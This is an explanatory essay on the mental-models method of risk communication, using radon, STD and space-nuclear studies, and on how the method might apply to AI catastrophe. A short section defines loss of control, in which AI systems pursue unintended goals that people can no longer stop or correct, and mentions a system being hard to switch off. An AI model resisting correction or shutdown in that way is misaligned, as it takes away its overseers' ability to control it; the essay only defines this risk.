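# The Mental-Models Approach to Risk Communication Applied to AI Catastrophe

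## What is the mental-models approach, and what does AI catastrophe mean here?

The mental-models approach is a procedure for designing messages about a hazard. Its users chart what specialists know about the hazard, hold open-ended interviews to learn what the public believes about it, and then write messages that address the differences relevant to a choice the public has to make. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the approach around 1990. They and others have since applied it to dozens of subjects, including household radon, vaccines, river flooding and breast cancer. AI catastrophe is a less obvious candidate because it has not happened and specialists disagree about how it would.

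The mental-models approach belongs to the field of risk communication. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who helped invent the approach, define risk communication as an exchange of information that helps someone decide well about a possible harm. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) defines it more widely, as any interactive exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups and institutions. A leaflet on whether to vaccinate a child fits both definitions, but a national argument about whether to build a technology at all fits the Council's more easily.

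Radon illustrates the other terms. It is a radioactive gas that rises out of soil and rock and enters houses through cracks in the foundation. Breathing it for years raises the risk of lung cancer. A homeowner who hears that her basement contains radon will form some idea of what that means, even if nobody has ever explained radon to her. That idea is her *mental model*, the set of beliefs a person uses to explain how something works and to predict what it will do. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers interviewed people about radon, they found that many took it for a long-lasting contaminant, like the poisons at an old toxic-waste dump. The *lay model* consists of beliefs like these, drawn from interviews with non-specialists.

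Radon decays, with half of it gone in under four days, so a house clears once a fan or a sealed crack keeps new gas out. Toxic waste does linger, so it is reasonable, though mistaken, for people who reason from it to think that radon contaminates a house permanently. An owner who believes this may see no reason to test, because she could only learn that her house is ruined.

The *expert model* combines what specialists know about the same hazard. It usually takes the form of an *influence diagram*, a chart of factors joined by arrows. An arrow means that knowing one factor should change what one expects of another. In Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's example, knowing a person's age should change one's prediction of whether they will get severe COVID-19. No single expert has to know everything in the diagram, and for most hazards none does, because the relevant knowledge is spread across several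 disciplines.

A difference between the lay and expert models is a *gap*. People may lack a belief that the experts hold, or hold a mistaken one, as with radon. Experts can also be the ones missing something. In Kenya, researchers used the approach to learn why farmers rejected a chemical dip that would have disinfected poultry carcasses and cut food-borne illness. The food-safety experts had not known that shoppers avoided treated carcasses for fear of the chemical. Explaining bacteria to farmers would not have solved this, and the right response was to add shoppers' avoidance to the experts' chart.

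### Why the method arose at Carnegie Mellon

In the 1980s, people who wrote leaflets about hazards typically began by asking technical experts what the public should be told. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) describes this practice and its results. Nobody studied what the audience already believed or which decisions it faced, and the staff and expert committees who approved the drafts might know very little about the readers. When readers missed the point, the communicators could conclude that the public was stupid or hysterical, and give it less information and less respect the next time. Morgan and colleagues suspected that ill will explained only some of these failures, and that more often communicators had no systematic way to find out what people knew and needed to know.

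A 1988 sentence that the National Research Council committee criticized is an example of such writing. It told readers that the risk of dying from radon could equal or exceed the 2 per cent risk of dying in a car accident for anyone who lived twenty years at levels above about 25 picocuries per litre. The committee objected that the comparison didn't state how much driving it assumed, ignored any harm short of death and used a unit unfamiliar to most people. One could add that even a reader who understood every number would not have learned that a homeowner can get rid of the gas.

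In *Risk Communication*, the handbook containing that chapter, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues name the people who set out to improve risk communication. M. Granger Morgan (an engineering professor, not the Kara Morgan of the 2023 article) and Indira Nair brought natural science and engineering. Fischhoff, Greg Fischer and Emilie Roth brought psychology, and Lester Lave brought economics. Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, who became the handbook's other two authors, were among the project's doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. The National Science Foundation provided the core funding, and the Electric Power Research Institute, the Environmental Protection Agency and others contributed more. Besides radon, the early subjects included climate change, the fields around power lines, nuclear energy sources on spacecraft, and sexually transmitted disease.

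The team intended the method for hazards that arise from complicated or unfamiliar processes, where a reader's existing picture of the process determines how she interprets a warning. They did not think every warning needed this much work. "Don't smoke in bed" is simple, and people who ignore it still understand it.

Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, gives a more personal account of how the field got there. He lists the beliefs that risk managers pass through, each beginning "All we have to do is". At first they think it is enough to get the numbers right, then to tell people the numbers, then to explain what the numbers mean. Later they learn that they must also show people the benefits, treat them decently and make them partners. Fischhoff admits that this history is speculative, since nobody had documented it systematically. He introduces the mental-models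 approach under the third belief, as a way of explaining, and thinks risk managers who use it still have to learn the later lessons.

Fischhoff says the approach was prompted by a limit in related work. Jon Merz, another doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, wanted to know which facts a patient needs before consenting to surgery. He built an explicit model of a patient's decision about carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck. He then calculated how much the expected value of the choice would change if the patient learned about each possible side effect. Only a few of them made any practical difference. Fischhoff concluded that doctors should hide nothing, but should above all make sure that patients understand those few.

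This is a strict test of whether a fact is *decision-relevant*, meaning that it can change which option a person should choose given her own aims. But Merz's calculation assumed that the patient knew nothing to begin with and could stop learning once she had a handful of estimates. The first assumption often holds for an unfamiliar operation but fails for hazards people already have ideas about, such as radon. The second fails for people who want to know how a risky process works, perhaps because they live near a plant and want to keep an eye on it. The mental-models approach addresses the first problem with interviews and the second with an influence diagram, which shows a process as well as its probabilities.

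### The deficit model and the turn to dialogue

Social scientists call the habit of blaming the audience the *deficit model*. The model assumes that the public disagrees with experts out of ignorance, so more facts will bring agreement. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff think it tempts scientists partly because it flatters them, letting them feel both cleverer than everyone else and underappreciated.

By around 1990 people who worked on risk had largely turned against the idea that communication should win the public over to the experts' view. Sandman's one-page handout, *The Four Stages of Risk Communication* (1991), describes organisations moving through four stages. In the "stonewall" stage they ignore the public, and in the "missionary" stage they show the public why it is wrong. In the third stage, dialogue, they also learn where the public is right and they are wrong. The fourth is an internal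 change that makes dialogue seem natural. The National Research Council committee likewise judged success by whether those involved understand the issues better and feel adequately informed, within the limits of what anyone knows, rather than by whether they accept the communicator's view. The committee pointed out that people have different interests and values, so better understanding need not bring them to the same conclusion.

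The committee wanted organisations to hear outsiders early and often, but it also wrote that openness does not ordinarily give outsiders the power to decide what the organisation does. Practice has lagged behind even this limited dialogue. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff say that the shift to dialogue never really reached the natural sciences. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which began to build a risk-communication programme in 2003 and later disbanded its social-science support staff. Its advisory committee on risk communication had not met since 2018.

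It is debatable how far the mental-models approach departs from the deficit model. In Fischhoff's short 1995 account, researchers start from a diagram of the hazard as science understands it, then write messages that fill gaps, reinforce correct beliefs and correct misconceptions, so information flows only from expert to public. In the 2023 account, they start with the audience's goals and options before consulting any scientist, and they revise the expert model when interviews reveal something the experts left out, as in Kenya. Information then flows both ways, but the interviews still follow a chart that specialists drew, and specialists decide which lay beliefs count as misconceptions. This seems harmless for radon, because the physics of radioactive decay is not in doubt, but it matters much more where specialists disagree.

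### Two other things called mental models

Much writing about AI uses the phrase "mental model", often with another meaning, and confusing the meanings makes it look as if there is far more relevant research than there is.

Software designers use the term "mental model" for a user's idea of how a product works. Someone who thinks that a chatbot looks up each answer in a database has a poor mental model, because it will lead her to trust invented references. Researchers study such ideas to make products easier and safer to use. The psychology is much the same as in the radon case: Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) say in *Designing Risk Communications* that the Carnegie Mellon approach builds on mental-models research and on studies of how people understand texts. But here the mental model is of a product rather than a hazard. A person can know exactly why a chatbot invents references and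 have no view on whether, or how, AI could kill large numbers of people.

Some survey researchers use "mental model" to mean a pattern of ratings. They ask respondents how likely, how risky and how beneficial they find a list of possible AI developments, then plot the averages on a map. Unlike interviews, such surveys can cover many people cheaply, but they miss the reasoning behind the ratings. Suppose that two respondents both rate an AI takeover as very unlikely, one because she assumes that engineers could always switch the machine off, the other because she thinks that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. A message explaining why a system might be hard to switch off would address the first respondent's belief but not the second's, and the second might even see it as more exaggeration.

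In the Carnegie Mellon sense, a mental model is a person's set of beliefs about the causes and consequences of a hazard. Researchers interview people to draw out these beliefs in their own words, compare the beliefs with a chart of the hazard, and then use surveys to measure how common each belief is.

### What counts as AI catastrophe

*AI catastrophe* means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Biased hiring software, voice-cloning fraud, and job losses from automation can cause serious harm, but they fall outside the term unless they reach that scale. The definition implies nothing about how likely such a catastrophe is.

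Writers on AI catastrophe usually distinguish three forms. In *misuse*, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by getting a model's help to make a biological weapon. In *loss of control*, AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, and people can no longer stop or correct them. In a *gradual loss of human influence*, companies, governments and individuals hand tasks and decisions to AI one after another until people have little say in how their societies run, with no single moment when things went wrong. These forms have different causes, so a chart that suits one may leave out most of what matters in another.

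Catastrophes also expose a disagreement about what "risk" means. Fischhoff reports that one of the earliest findings in the study of risk perception was that experts and lay people might agree on how many deaths a technology causes in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is. One possible reason is that lay people give more weight to a technology's potential for disaster. He says the size of that potential is a scientific question, but how much weight to give it is a question of public policy, so an expert who gives it little weight has not shown that the public is mistaken. Past deaths can't help people judge the risk of AI catastrophe, so the judgment depends entirely on AI's potential for disaster.

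The mental-models approach fits AI catastrophe awkwardly because it needs an expert model to compare with people's beliefs, and a decision that determines which gaps between the two matter. Atman and colleagues proposed the approach for messages that help lay people with complex decisions, and Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, describe it as a decision-analytic framework. Radon met both requirements because specialists agreed on how the gas gets into a house and how to get it out, and homeowners could test their basements and pay for a fan. AI specialists disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious prospect and how it would happen, so anyone who draws a single influence diagram takes a side. It is also unclear what citizens who understood the danger could do about it. The decision requirement can be loosened somewhat, since Fischhoff also meant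 the approach for people who only hope to follow the public debate over a technology. The expert model is harder to do without, because researchers would have nothing to compare their interviews with.

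## How does a mental-models study proceed, step by step?

In their handbook, Morgan and colleagues divide a study into five steps. Researchers build an expert model of the hazard, interview a small number of people about it, survey a larger number to see how common the interviewees' beliefs are, draft a message, and test the draft on readers. Each step depends on the one before it, so a poor early choice can affect the final message without anyone noticing.

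Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also count five steps but divide the work differently. They treat finding the relevant science and arranging it in a diagram as two steps, and comparing the interviews with the diagram as another. They combine drafting and testing in the last step and leave out the survey. Without the survey, a team will know what people believe but not how many people hold each belief. That may be good enough for a website that can cover everything, but less so for a leaflet limited to three points.

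### Building the expert model

Decision analysts invented the influence diagram to summarise uncertain choices so that specialists and decision makers could discuss them. Morgan and colleagues borrowed it, as they explain in the chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (2001). Radon has a fairly simple diagram, and the version that follows has fourteen factors.

The influence diagram for radon starts with the radium in the soil and rock under the house, which determines how much radon the soil gas contains. How much of that gas gets indoors depends on the openings in the foundation and on how strongly the house draws air from the ground, which it does when warm air rises and lowers the pressure in the basement. Well water can add a little more radon, while fresh air and radioactive decay remove it. Together these factors determine the concentration in the rooms. That concentration and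 the hours people spend at home determine the dose to their lungs, and the dose, together with smoking, determines their chance of lung cancer. The diagram also includes two choices the owner can make, whether to test and whether to repair. An arrow runs from the test to the repair because the result may change the owner's decision, and another runs from the repair to the later radon concentration.

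Researchers can build such a chart in several ways. In the *assembly method*, they list every factor they can think of and then work out how the factors are connected. In the *exposure-to-effects method*, they start from a template that follows the hazard from its origin to the harm it does, as the radon description above does. This gives an orderly chain, but it leaves out factors such as an owner's fear that a bad reading will lower the price of her house, which someone using the assembly method might well list.

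An engineer might also draw up a balance. When conditions in a house are steady, as much radon leaves each hour as enters, so (ignoring the little radon in outdoor air):

concentration = entry rate ÷ [volume of the house × (ventilation rate + decay rate)]

Decay removes about 0.75% of radon each hour. A house that exchanges half its air every hour loses radon more than sixty times as fast through ventilation. Decay therefore barely affects the concentration, and an expert could reasonably leave it out of the diagram. But someone who thinks of radon as a lasting contaminant needs to know that it decays.

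Even so, most of what specialists know has to stay out of the diagram. Morgan and colleagues point out that an expert on indoor radon knows far more than most people need, much of it arcane or irrelevant to any choice they face. Their rule is to settle which decisions the message should inform and limit the diagram to what bears on them. They add that the experts may help to define the decisions, because they know the remedies. Consulting them is sensible, but it can narrow the study early. A radon specialist will think of testing and installing a fan, which suits an owner, but a tenant has to decide whether to ask her landlord for a test and what to do if he refuses.

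Researchers then ask outside specialists to check the draft. For *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance*, Vonken, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) drafted a diagram from two official websites, grouping factors under causes, consequences and actions. They then discussed it with three specialists, who first looked at three example diagrams to understand the task. The specialist in infection prevention added patient-related causes, and another added the vaccination of hospital staff. The team also checked the result against a presentation by an orthopaedic surgeon.

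All three specialists called the diagram a good representation and kept to its three headings. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the team had found the specialists through its own network and had chosen the headings before they commented. People who correct a draft tend to accept its outline. The evidence would have been better if each specialist had started with a blank sheet and arrived at the same headings.

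The choice of specialists matters too. In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), Bostrom cites a finding by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith that life scientists judge nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists do. University scientists also saw more risk than business consultants did. A different panel on radon might give a different estimate of deaths, but it would still describe the gas entering through the same cracks. Specialists disagree about the mechanism of AI catastrophe itself, so the choice of panel could determine the whole diagram.

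### Interviewing without teaching

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) say in *Mental Models Interviews* that the diagram has to be nearly finished before anyone designs the interview, because it sets the topics. They want interviewees to talk as much as possible while the interviewer imposes as little as possible of anyone else's ideas or vocabulary, so interviewers know which subjects they hope to hear about but must avoid bringing them up.

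The interview moves slowly from general questions to specific ones. The interviewer starts with something like "Tell me about radon" and lets the person talk until she runs out of things to say. Then he follows up everything she mentioned, using her own words: "You said it comes up through the floor. Can you tell me more about that?" Next he turns to the broad headings of the diagram and asks how people come into contact with radon, what it does to them and what anyone can do about it. He leaves particular points, such as whether radon stays in a house once it has got in, until the end. He keeps track of the diagram's topics on a worksheet.

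Interviewers ask specific questions last because a question can give people an idea they didn't already have. If the interviewer asks a woman whether radon causes lung cancer, she learns that somebody thinks it might, and she may mention lung cancer several times in the next half hour. A reader of the transcript then can't tell whether she believed it before the interview. Interviewers avoid correcting people during the interview for the same reason. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) reproduce conversations from the radon study in *Sample transcripts of mental model interviews*. In one of them, the interviewee asks for information and the interviewer puts off answering. Morgan and colleagues admit that this first study did not fully follow all the guidelines they later wrote, so its findings warrant a little caution.

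Open interviews also leave gaps, because people rarely say everything they know. van den Broek, Luomba and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, had thirty Tanzanian fishers explain in two ways why the stock of Nile perch in Lake Victoria was changing. The fishers first answered open questions in an interview, then arranged pictures of fifteen possible causes on a screen and joined them with arrows. The two sets of models had similar content overall, but the models made with pictures were more complex.

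The fishers may have known about the added causes all along and been reminded of them by the pictures, or the pictures may have suggested causes they had never considered. The design can't separate these explanations, because every fisher did the interview first. Van den Broek and colleagues chose that order because showing the pictures first would probably have influenced what people said afterwards. The interviews were also short, averaging under nine minutes. Similarly, a person interviewed about radon who never mentions smoking may still know that it causes lung cancer, because the interview shows only what came to mind.

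Some researchers replace the conversation with written questions to save time, though they then can't prompt people for more. Vonken and colleagues did this because clinicians are busy. Twelve people gave usable answers, and ten others left the questions about antibiotic resistance blank. Half of the twelve considered themselves experts on the subject, so the lay model came partly from people who could have helped draw the expert one. The team recognised that interviews might have produced richer answers. They compared the replies with earlier studies of healthcare professionals and found three missing causes, including patients' demands for antibiotics and advertising by drug companies.

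### How many people, and which ones

Researchers usually hold twenty to thirty interviews, because new beliefs rarely come up after that. If a share *p* of the population would express a certain belief in an interview, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees will express it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a belief that one person in ten would express, twenty interviews give an 88 per cent chance of hearing it and thirty give 96 per cent. Another thirty interviews would raise the chance only to 99.8 per cent. Thirty interviews would probably miss a belief that one person in a hundred would express, since the chance of hearing it is 26 per cent.

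The formula assumes random sampling, but most interview studies rely on volunteers. This could matter a good deal for radon. Bostrom reports on a survey by radiation-control officials and the Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1990s, in which 39 per cent of people in Georgia had never heard of radon. The figure was 31 per cent among white respondents and 60 per cent among non-white respondents. A team that recruits homeowners through an advertisement about radon will meet few people who have never heard of it. The team may then write a brochure that corrects subtle errors, when the public mainly needs to be told that radon exists.

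### Coding and scoring the transcripts

Once the interviews are typed up, coders match the statements in them to factors in the diagram. Suppose a homeowner says of radon, "It comes up out of the ground and gets in through the basement, and once it's in the walls you're stuck with it." A coder would assign the first part to radon in the soil gas and the second to openings in the foundation. Nothing in the diagram matches the third part, so the coder records it as a new belief. Coders also note whether she volunteered a belief or expressed it only after a specific question.

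Coding the interviews takes judgment. An interviewee who calls radon "pollution from the ground" might mean a naturally occurring gas from the rock or chemicals that a factory buried. A coder working from the expert diagram may assume the meaning that fits it. Van den Broek and colleagues warn that sorting people's own words into common categories leaves room for the researcher's influence. The usual precaution is for two people to code the same transcripts separately and compare the results.

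Coding also lets researchers turn an interview into numbers. *Characterizing Mental Models of Hazardous Processes* (1992), by Ann Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan, does this for the radon interviews. It measures *completeness*, the share of the expert model's factors that a person mentions, and also the share of the person's own beliefs that appear in the expert model. It also examines *specificity*, or how detailed those beliefs are. For example, "it makes you ill" and "it causes lung cancer" refer to the same part of the diagram, but the second is more detailed.

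In an invented example, a homeowner mentions six of the fourteen factors above: radon in the soil gas, openings in the foundation, fresh air, time spent at home, lung cancer and testing. Her completeness is therefore 43 per cent. She also expresses three beliefs that are not in the diagram: that radon comes from waste dumps, affects house plants and never goes away. Six of her nine beliefs, or 67 per cent, match the expert model.

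Her neighbour mentions only that radon comes from the soil, that you can test for it and that a contractor can fix it. She scores 21 per cent for completeness, half the first woman's score, yet she is better placed to protect herself. A completeness score counts every factor equally, although some matter more to the decision. The scores are therefore useful for describing or comparing groups, but researchers can't tell from the scores alone which gaps a brochure should address.

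A person also has to read the off-diagram beliefs. Some are plain mistakes, and others overstate something true but minor. Bostrom mentions people who think radon exposure comes mainly from industrial or mining waste, such as uranium mill tailings. Tailings do give off radon, but for most people the main source is soil gas under the house. She observes that lay errors come more often from missing details, or from a focus on something peripheral, than from a wholly wrong picture. An off-diagram belief can also be something the experts overlooked, like the Kenyan shoppers' fear of disinfected poultry.

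### What the radon interviews found

Most of the two dozen people in the radon interviews knew that radon was a gas, that it came from underground and that a test kit could detect it. More than half linked it to cancer. But more than half also believed that it affected plants, more than a third thought it contaminated the blood, and some thought it caused breast cancer, while only two mentioned that it decays.

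Because of that last gap, people could compare radon with toxic waste and believe that a contaminated house stays contaminated. Someone who only counted their correct statements could have concluded that they understood radon well enough, but the errors were in what they inferred from those statements.

### The confirmatory survey

Interviews reveal which beliefs exist, but there are too few of them to show reliably how common each belief is. If half of 24 interviewees believe something, the true share in the population could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, even with a random sample. With 100 interviewees, the range narrows to about 40 to 60. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmatory Questionnaires*, note that a hundred or more interviews should give fairly accurate estimates but would be too expensive. A questionnaire is much cheaper, so researchers turn the beliefs from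 the interviews into statements and ask a larger sample about each one.

LePrevost, Blanchard and Cope (2011), in *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, did only this step. They took the expert beliefs from published toxicology and had three toxicologists confirm them. They took the lay beliefs from earlier interviews and focus groups, where farmworkers had said, for instance, that they could detect a dangerous pesticide by its smell and that skin kept pesticides out. They turned these beliefs into nineteen statements, and 43 people who teach farmworkers about pesticides rated their agreement with each on a six-point scale.

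The researchers revised the wording over several rounds. Specialists in science education thought that "chemical structure" would put off ordinary readers, so the researchers changed it to "the family of chemicals". They removed a statement about judging a product's danger by whether it kills bugs, weeds or plant diseases after an entomologist objected that insecticides range from soap to a highly toxic carbamate. This kind of survey works only with statements that specialists would mark the same way.

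The educators agreed with the toxicologists on nearly everything. They scored lower on two items, which asked how much they worried about losing the ability to have children and about ending up in the emergency room. The scoring counts more worry as a more expert belief. But an educator might be unworried because she handles pesticides carefully, as a toxicologist would presumably want. So some items measure concern rather than knowledge.

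LePrevost and colleagues used a six-point scale so that nobody could give a neutral answer. But a person who has never wondered whether radon stays in a house must then pick a side, and the researchers will record her guess as a belief. Bostrom and colleagues gave readers of radon brochures a true-false test on which they could say how unsure they were. This format seems better for an unfamiliar hazard.

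Ratings of listed statements can also understate the differences between them. When Vonken and colleagues asked 55 clinicians to rate the causes and consequences of antibiotic resistance and the remedies for it, no item stood out strongly. The clinicians may have thought everything mattered about equally, or people who see a long list of plausible causes may rate most of them as fairly important. The open questions avoid this problem because the clinicians had to think of the causes themselves, but only twelve people answered them.

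### Writing the brochure

Under Morgan and colleagues' rule for content, a message should concentrate on what people need to know and don't already know. Applying the rule to the radon interviews gives roughly the following.

| Belief in the interviews | Expert view | Effect on the owner's decision | What the writer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon comes up from the ground | Correct | Helps her understand the repair | Confirm it and build on it |
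| A test kit can detect radon | Correct | Essential | Add how to get one and read the result |
| A house with radon is ruined for good | Mistaken | Makes testing look pointless | Correct it and explain why |
| Radon causes breast cancer | Mistaken | Small | Say that the danger is lung cancer |
| Radon affects plants | Mistaken | None | Leave it out, or give it a line |

The belief about plants is more common than the belief about breast cancer, but it deserves less space. How common a belief is matters only once the writer has established that it affects the decision.

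Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend connecting the science to what the audience already thinks. Simply telling people that radon contamination isn't permanent would not address why they think it is. A writer could instead start from the comparison with toxic waste and show that it fails, because radon soon disappears once no more can get in. A homeowner who understands this can work out that testing is worthwhile.

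A brochure that covers only part of this could do harm. Bostrom warns that incomplete information can make people worry more without helping them control the risk. For example, a homeowner who thinks radon would ruin her house and reads only that it causes lung cancer will be more frightened and just as convinced that she can do nothing.

Atman and colleagues also treat a text's structure and organisation as design choices, and they used the mental-models approach to design two radon brochures. A writer could follow the gas from the soil to the lungs, for readers who want to understand the process, or follow the homeowner from the test to the repair, for readers who want to know what to do.

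While drafting, writers also decide which beliefs to call mistakes. Bostrom says that a misconception can be hard to tell from a disagreement, and gives the example of people who say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. People can feel very strong fields, so these people and the experts might have different situations in mind. But everyday fields are almost never that strong, so Bostrom concludes that this is probably a misconception. She could reach that conclusion because there were measurements, and without them the writer's own opinion would tend to decide.

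### Testing the draft

The simplest test is the *think-aloud protocol*. Someone from the intended audience reads the draft and says whatever comes to mind while a researcher records it. According to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, this can expose passages that readers find unclear or interpret differently than the experts intended, information they looked for and couldn't find, and a tone that puts them off. The writers then revise the draft and test it on new readers.

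Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Radon levels vary, so a single short test may mislead you." A reader might stop there and say, "So the tests don't work." The sentence is accurate and experts would have approved it, but the writer learns that it discouraged someone from testing and that she should say how long to leave the kit in place. A questionnaire at the end would probably have missed this because nobody would have thought to ask about it.

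In a think-aloud test, people read the page aloud to a researcher. They finish it because the researcher is there, and they may think harder about it than they would at home. The test can show that a sentence confuses readers, but not whether they would have read that far on their own.

Bostrom and colleagues evaluated three brochures about radon using the think-aloud method, a true-false test and problem solving, in which readers apply the information to a situation, such as advising a friend whose basement has a high reading. A reader can correctly mark "radon decays" as true and still not know what to tell the friend. If researchers take their questions from the same diagram that the writers used, the test will favour a brochure based on that diagram, which is one reason to check how the brochures were compared.

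## Do messages built this way work better than others?

People usually learn something from messages built with the mental-models approach. It is much less certain that they learn more than they would from a good message of another kind, because researchers have rarely compared the two. In *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, Boase and colleagues searched for published tests in February 2014. They found more than a hundred papers that applied the approach, but most of the researchers had stopped after the interviews or the survey, and only twelve studies included both a message and a test of it.

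Boase and colleagues did a scoping review, a quick survey of a field to judge whether a more thorough review would be worthwhile. Their abstract says that all twelve studies tested the message against a control and found a benefit on at least some measure, but the body of the review doesn't fully support either claim. Only eight studies had a control. Of the other four, two compared different versions of the same message, one tested people before and after they read a comic book about carbon monoxide, and one compared readers' scores with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These four can show that people learned, but not that the approach beat an alternative. Boase and colleagues also record that one study, on contraceptive pills, found no difference between the two brochures on any measure. Its only benefit was that readers of both brochures knew more afterwards.

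Two of the eight controlled studies also provide little evidence about rival messages. In one, the researchers compared their own radon brochure with seven others without giving any of them to readers. They found that theirs covered about as much but had a better structure. In the other, the control group got no message. In the remaining six studies, some readers got a mental-models message and others got something else to read.

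| Hazard | What the others received | Random allocation? | Knowledge | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | An existing brochure, or an unrelated task | Yes | Better | More favourable comments |
| Mobile-phone masts | A text about a Swiss abbey, or a newspaper article | Yes | Better | Choices about masts closer to the evidence |
| Sexually transmitted disease | A book with the same content, or commercial brochures | Yes | No difference | Less risky behaviour, by participants' own reports |
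| Contraceptive pills | Another brochure | Yes | No difference | No difference in attitudes or intentions |
| Nuclear power in space | Material from NASA | No | Better | No difference in attitudes |
| Workplace chemicals | An existing leaflet and brochure | No | Better understanding, judged from discussions and reading aloud | None |

The mental-models message taught people more than the control material in two of the four randomised studies and no more in the other two. The difference may lie in what the control groups received. The message did better than an unrelated article about an abbey in the phone mast study, and better than an existing radon brochure that may have been poor. It did no better than a book on sexually transmitted disease that contained everything in the message, or a brochure on contraceptive pills that followed standard recommendations for evidence-based patient information.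 Four studies are too few to rule out chance, but one would expect this pattern if other careful writers can teach people just as much.

### The video about sexually transmitted disease

The study that measured the most is a trial of an interactive video for teenage girls. Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe how they built the video in *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior* (2015). Most of the young women they interviewed could not identify moments when they might have changed how a sexual encounter went. Many thought condoms were pointless because they don't reduce the risk to zero. The women knew a fair amount about HIV but very little about other infections.

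The team designed the video around these findings. Viewers choose what a character does at four points in a story, and the video then pauses for thirty seconds so they can think about how they would handle the situation themselves. It shows risk on a scale that moves up and down, to convey that reducing risk is worthwhile even if some remains. It also separates viral from bacterial infections and explains which can be cured.

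Downs, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk*, randomly assigned 300 urban girls to an interactive video, a book with the same content, or commercially available brochures. The girls returned to the material one, three and six months later. Those who had the video were more likely to report abstaining from sex in the first three months, though it didn't urge abstinence, and they reported fewer condom failures in the next three. At six months they were also less likely to report that a doctor had diagnosed a sexually transmitted disease.

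This last result was a statistically significant difference in what the girls reported. Boase and colleagues mistakenly attribute it to clinical testing, which they say showed that girls in the control groups were twice as likely to be diagnosed. The laboratory test for chlamydia showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Self-reports can miss infections because many cause no symptoms at first, and a girl who never gets tested has no diagnosis to report. Girls may also give the answers they think researchers want to hear.

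The video's designers have not been consistent about this either. In the abstract of their 2015 article, they write that the trial showed a reduction in chlamydia infection, but in the text they say that the clinical tests were not significant and were underpowered (there were too few participants to detect a plausible effect). They also report that laboratory-confirmed chlamydia was less than half as common among African American girls who had the video as among those in the control groups. But they found this in a follow-up analysis, after noticing that viewers had picked stories by the race of the actors instead of the kind of relationship shown. A subgroup result found this way needs a new trial to confirm it.

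A larger, later trial of an updated video, *Seventeen Days*, did not confirm the earlier result. It enrolled 1,317 sexually active girls and young women, aged 14 to 19, at clinics in Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and gave half of them a video about safe driving instead. Six months later, 674 answered a survey. Those who had *Seventeen Days* knew slightly more about condoms and felt slightly more confident about using them, though each difference accounted for only about one per cent of the variation in scores. Their reported sexual behaviour did not differ significantly. Murray, Ashcraft and Downs, in *Evaluation of Video Intervention on Sex-Related Psychosocial and Behavioral Outcomes*, say that this trial too was underpowered to detect differences in behaviour. Many participants also never finished their first viewing. For both reasons, the trial doesn't show that the video fails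 to change behaviour.

Even if the video does change behaviour, the interviews may not be the reason. The girls who read the book got the same content, which the researchers had chosen in the same way, so the video's advantage must have come from something else, such as the acting, the choices or the pauses for rehearsal. Downs and colleagues took the rehearsal from social learning theory, which holds that people learn behaviour by watching and practising it. Other designers could use rehearsal without doing mental-models interviews.

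### Nuclear power in space

Some spacecraft carry nuclear reactors or radioactive material for power, and an accident could scatter the radioactive material. Almost nobody can personally do anything about this risk, so it is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than sexually transmitted disease is. Maharik and Fischhoff (1992), in *The Risks of Using Nuclear Energy Sources in Space*, compared the beliefs of thirty lay activists with an expert model. They found a complicated mix of strengths and weaknesses in those beliefs and used the findings to recommend what messages should say.

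The researchers then wrote a brochure. *Public perceptions of the risks of an unfamiliar technology*, the thesis from this work, describes an experiment comparing the brochure with material produced by NASA. The readers came from a nature society and answered 66 questions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "don't know" in the middle. Those who read the new brochure knew more than those who read the NASA material, but the two groups' attitudes to the technology did not differ significantly.

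That result is hard to reconcile with *Risk Knowledge and Risk Attitudes Regarding Nuclear Energy Sources in Space* (Maharik and Fischhoff, 1993), in which the same researchers found that people who knew more about the technology generally viewed it more favourably. The exceptions were two groups from organisations with strong pro-industry or pro-environment positions. Maharik and Fischhoff inferred that people will view a technology more favourably if its message reaches them, provided that there is a legitimate case for it and opinion is not already too polarised.

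The better brochure did not produce more favourable readers, though it should have if knowledge made people more favourable. The gain in knowledge may have been too small to shift attitudes detectably. Members of a nature society may have held firmer opinions than most people, like the environmental group in the other studies. Or attitudes may influence knowledge, with people who like space travel reading more about it. The researchers also did not allocate readers at random, so the groups may have differed before they read anything. The experiment does not show which of these explanations apply, but it is a reason not to assume that a better-informed public will move towards any particular view.

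### A single mistake about magnetic fields

The third test concerned one narrow error. People who live near high-voltage power lines sometimes worry about the magnetic fields, and most believe that any line they can see exposes them to a strong one. But the field usually weakens with the square of the distance, so a field of 100 units at 20 metres would be 25 at 40 metres and 4 at 100 metres.

Read and Morgan (1998), in *The Efficacy of Different Methods for Informing the Public*, explained this in several ways, using graphs or pictures with varying amounts of text. They recruited 112 members of two American universities who had studied no physics beyond high school, tested them before and after, and compared them with people who got no explanation. The error was easy to correct, and which explanation people received made no apparent difference.

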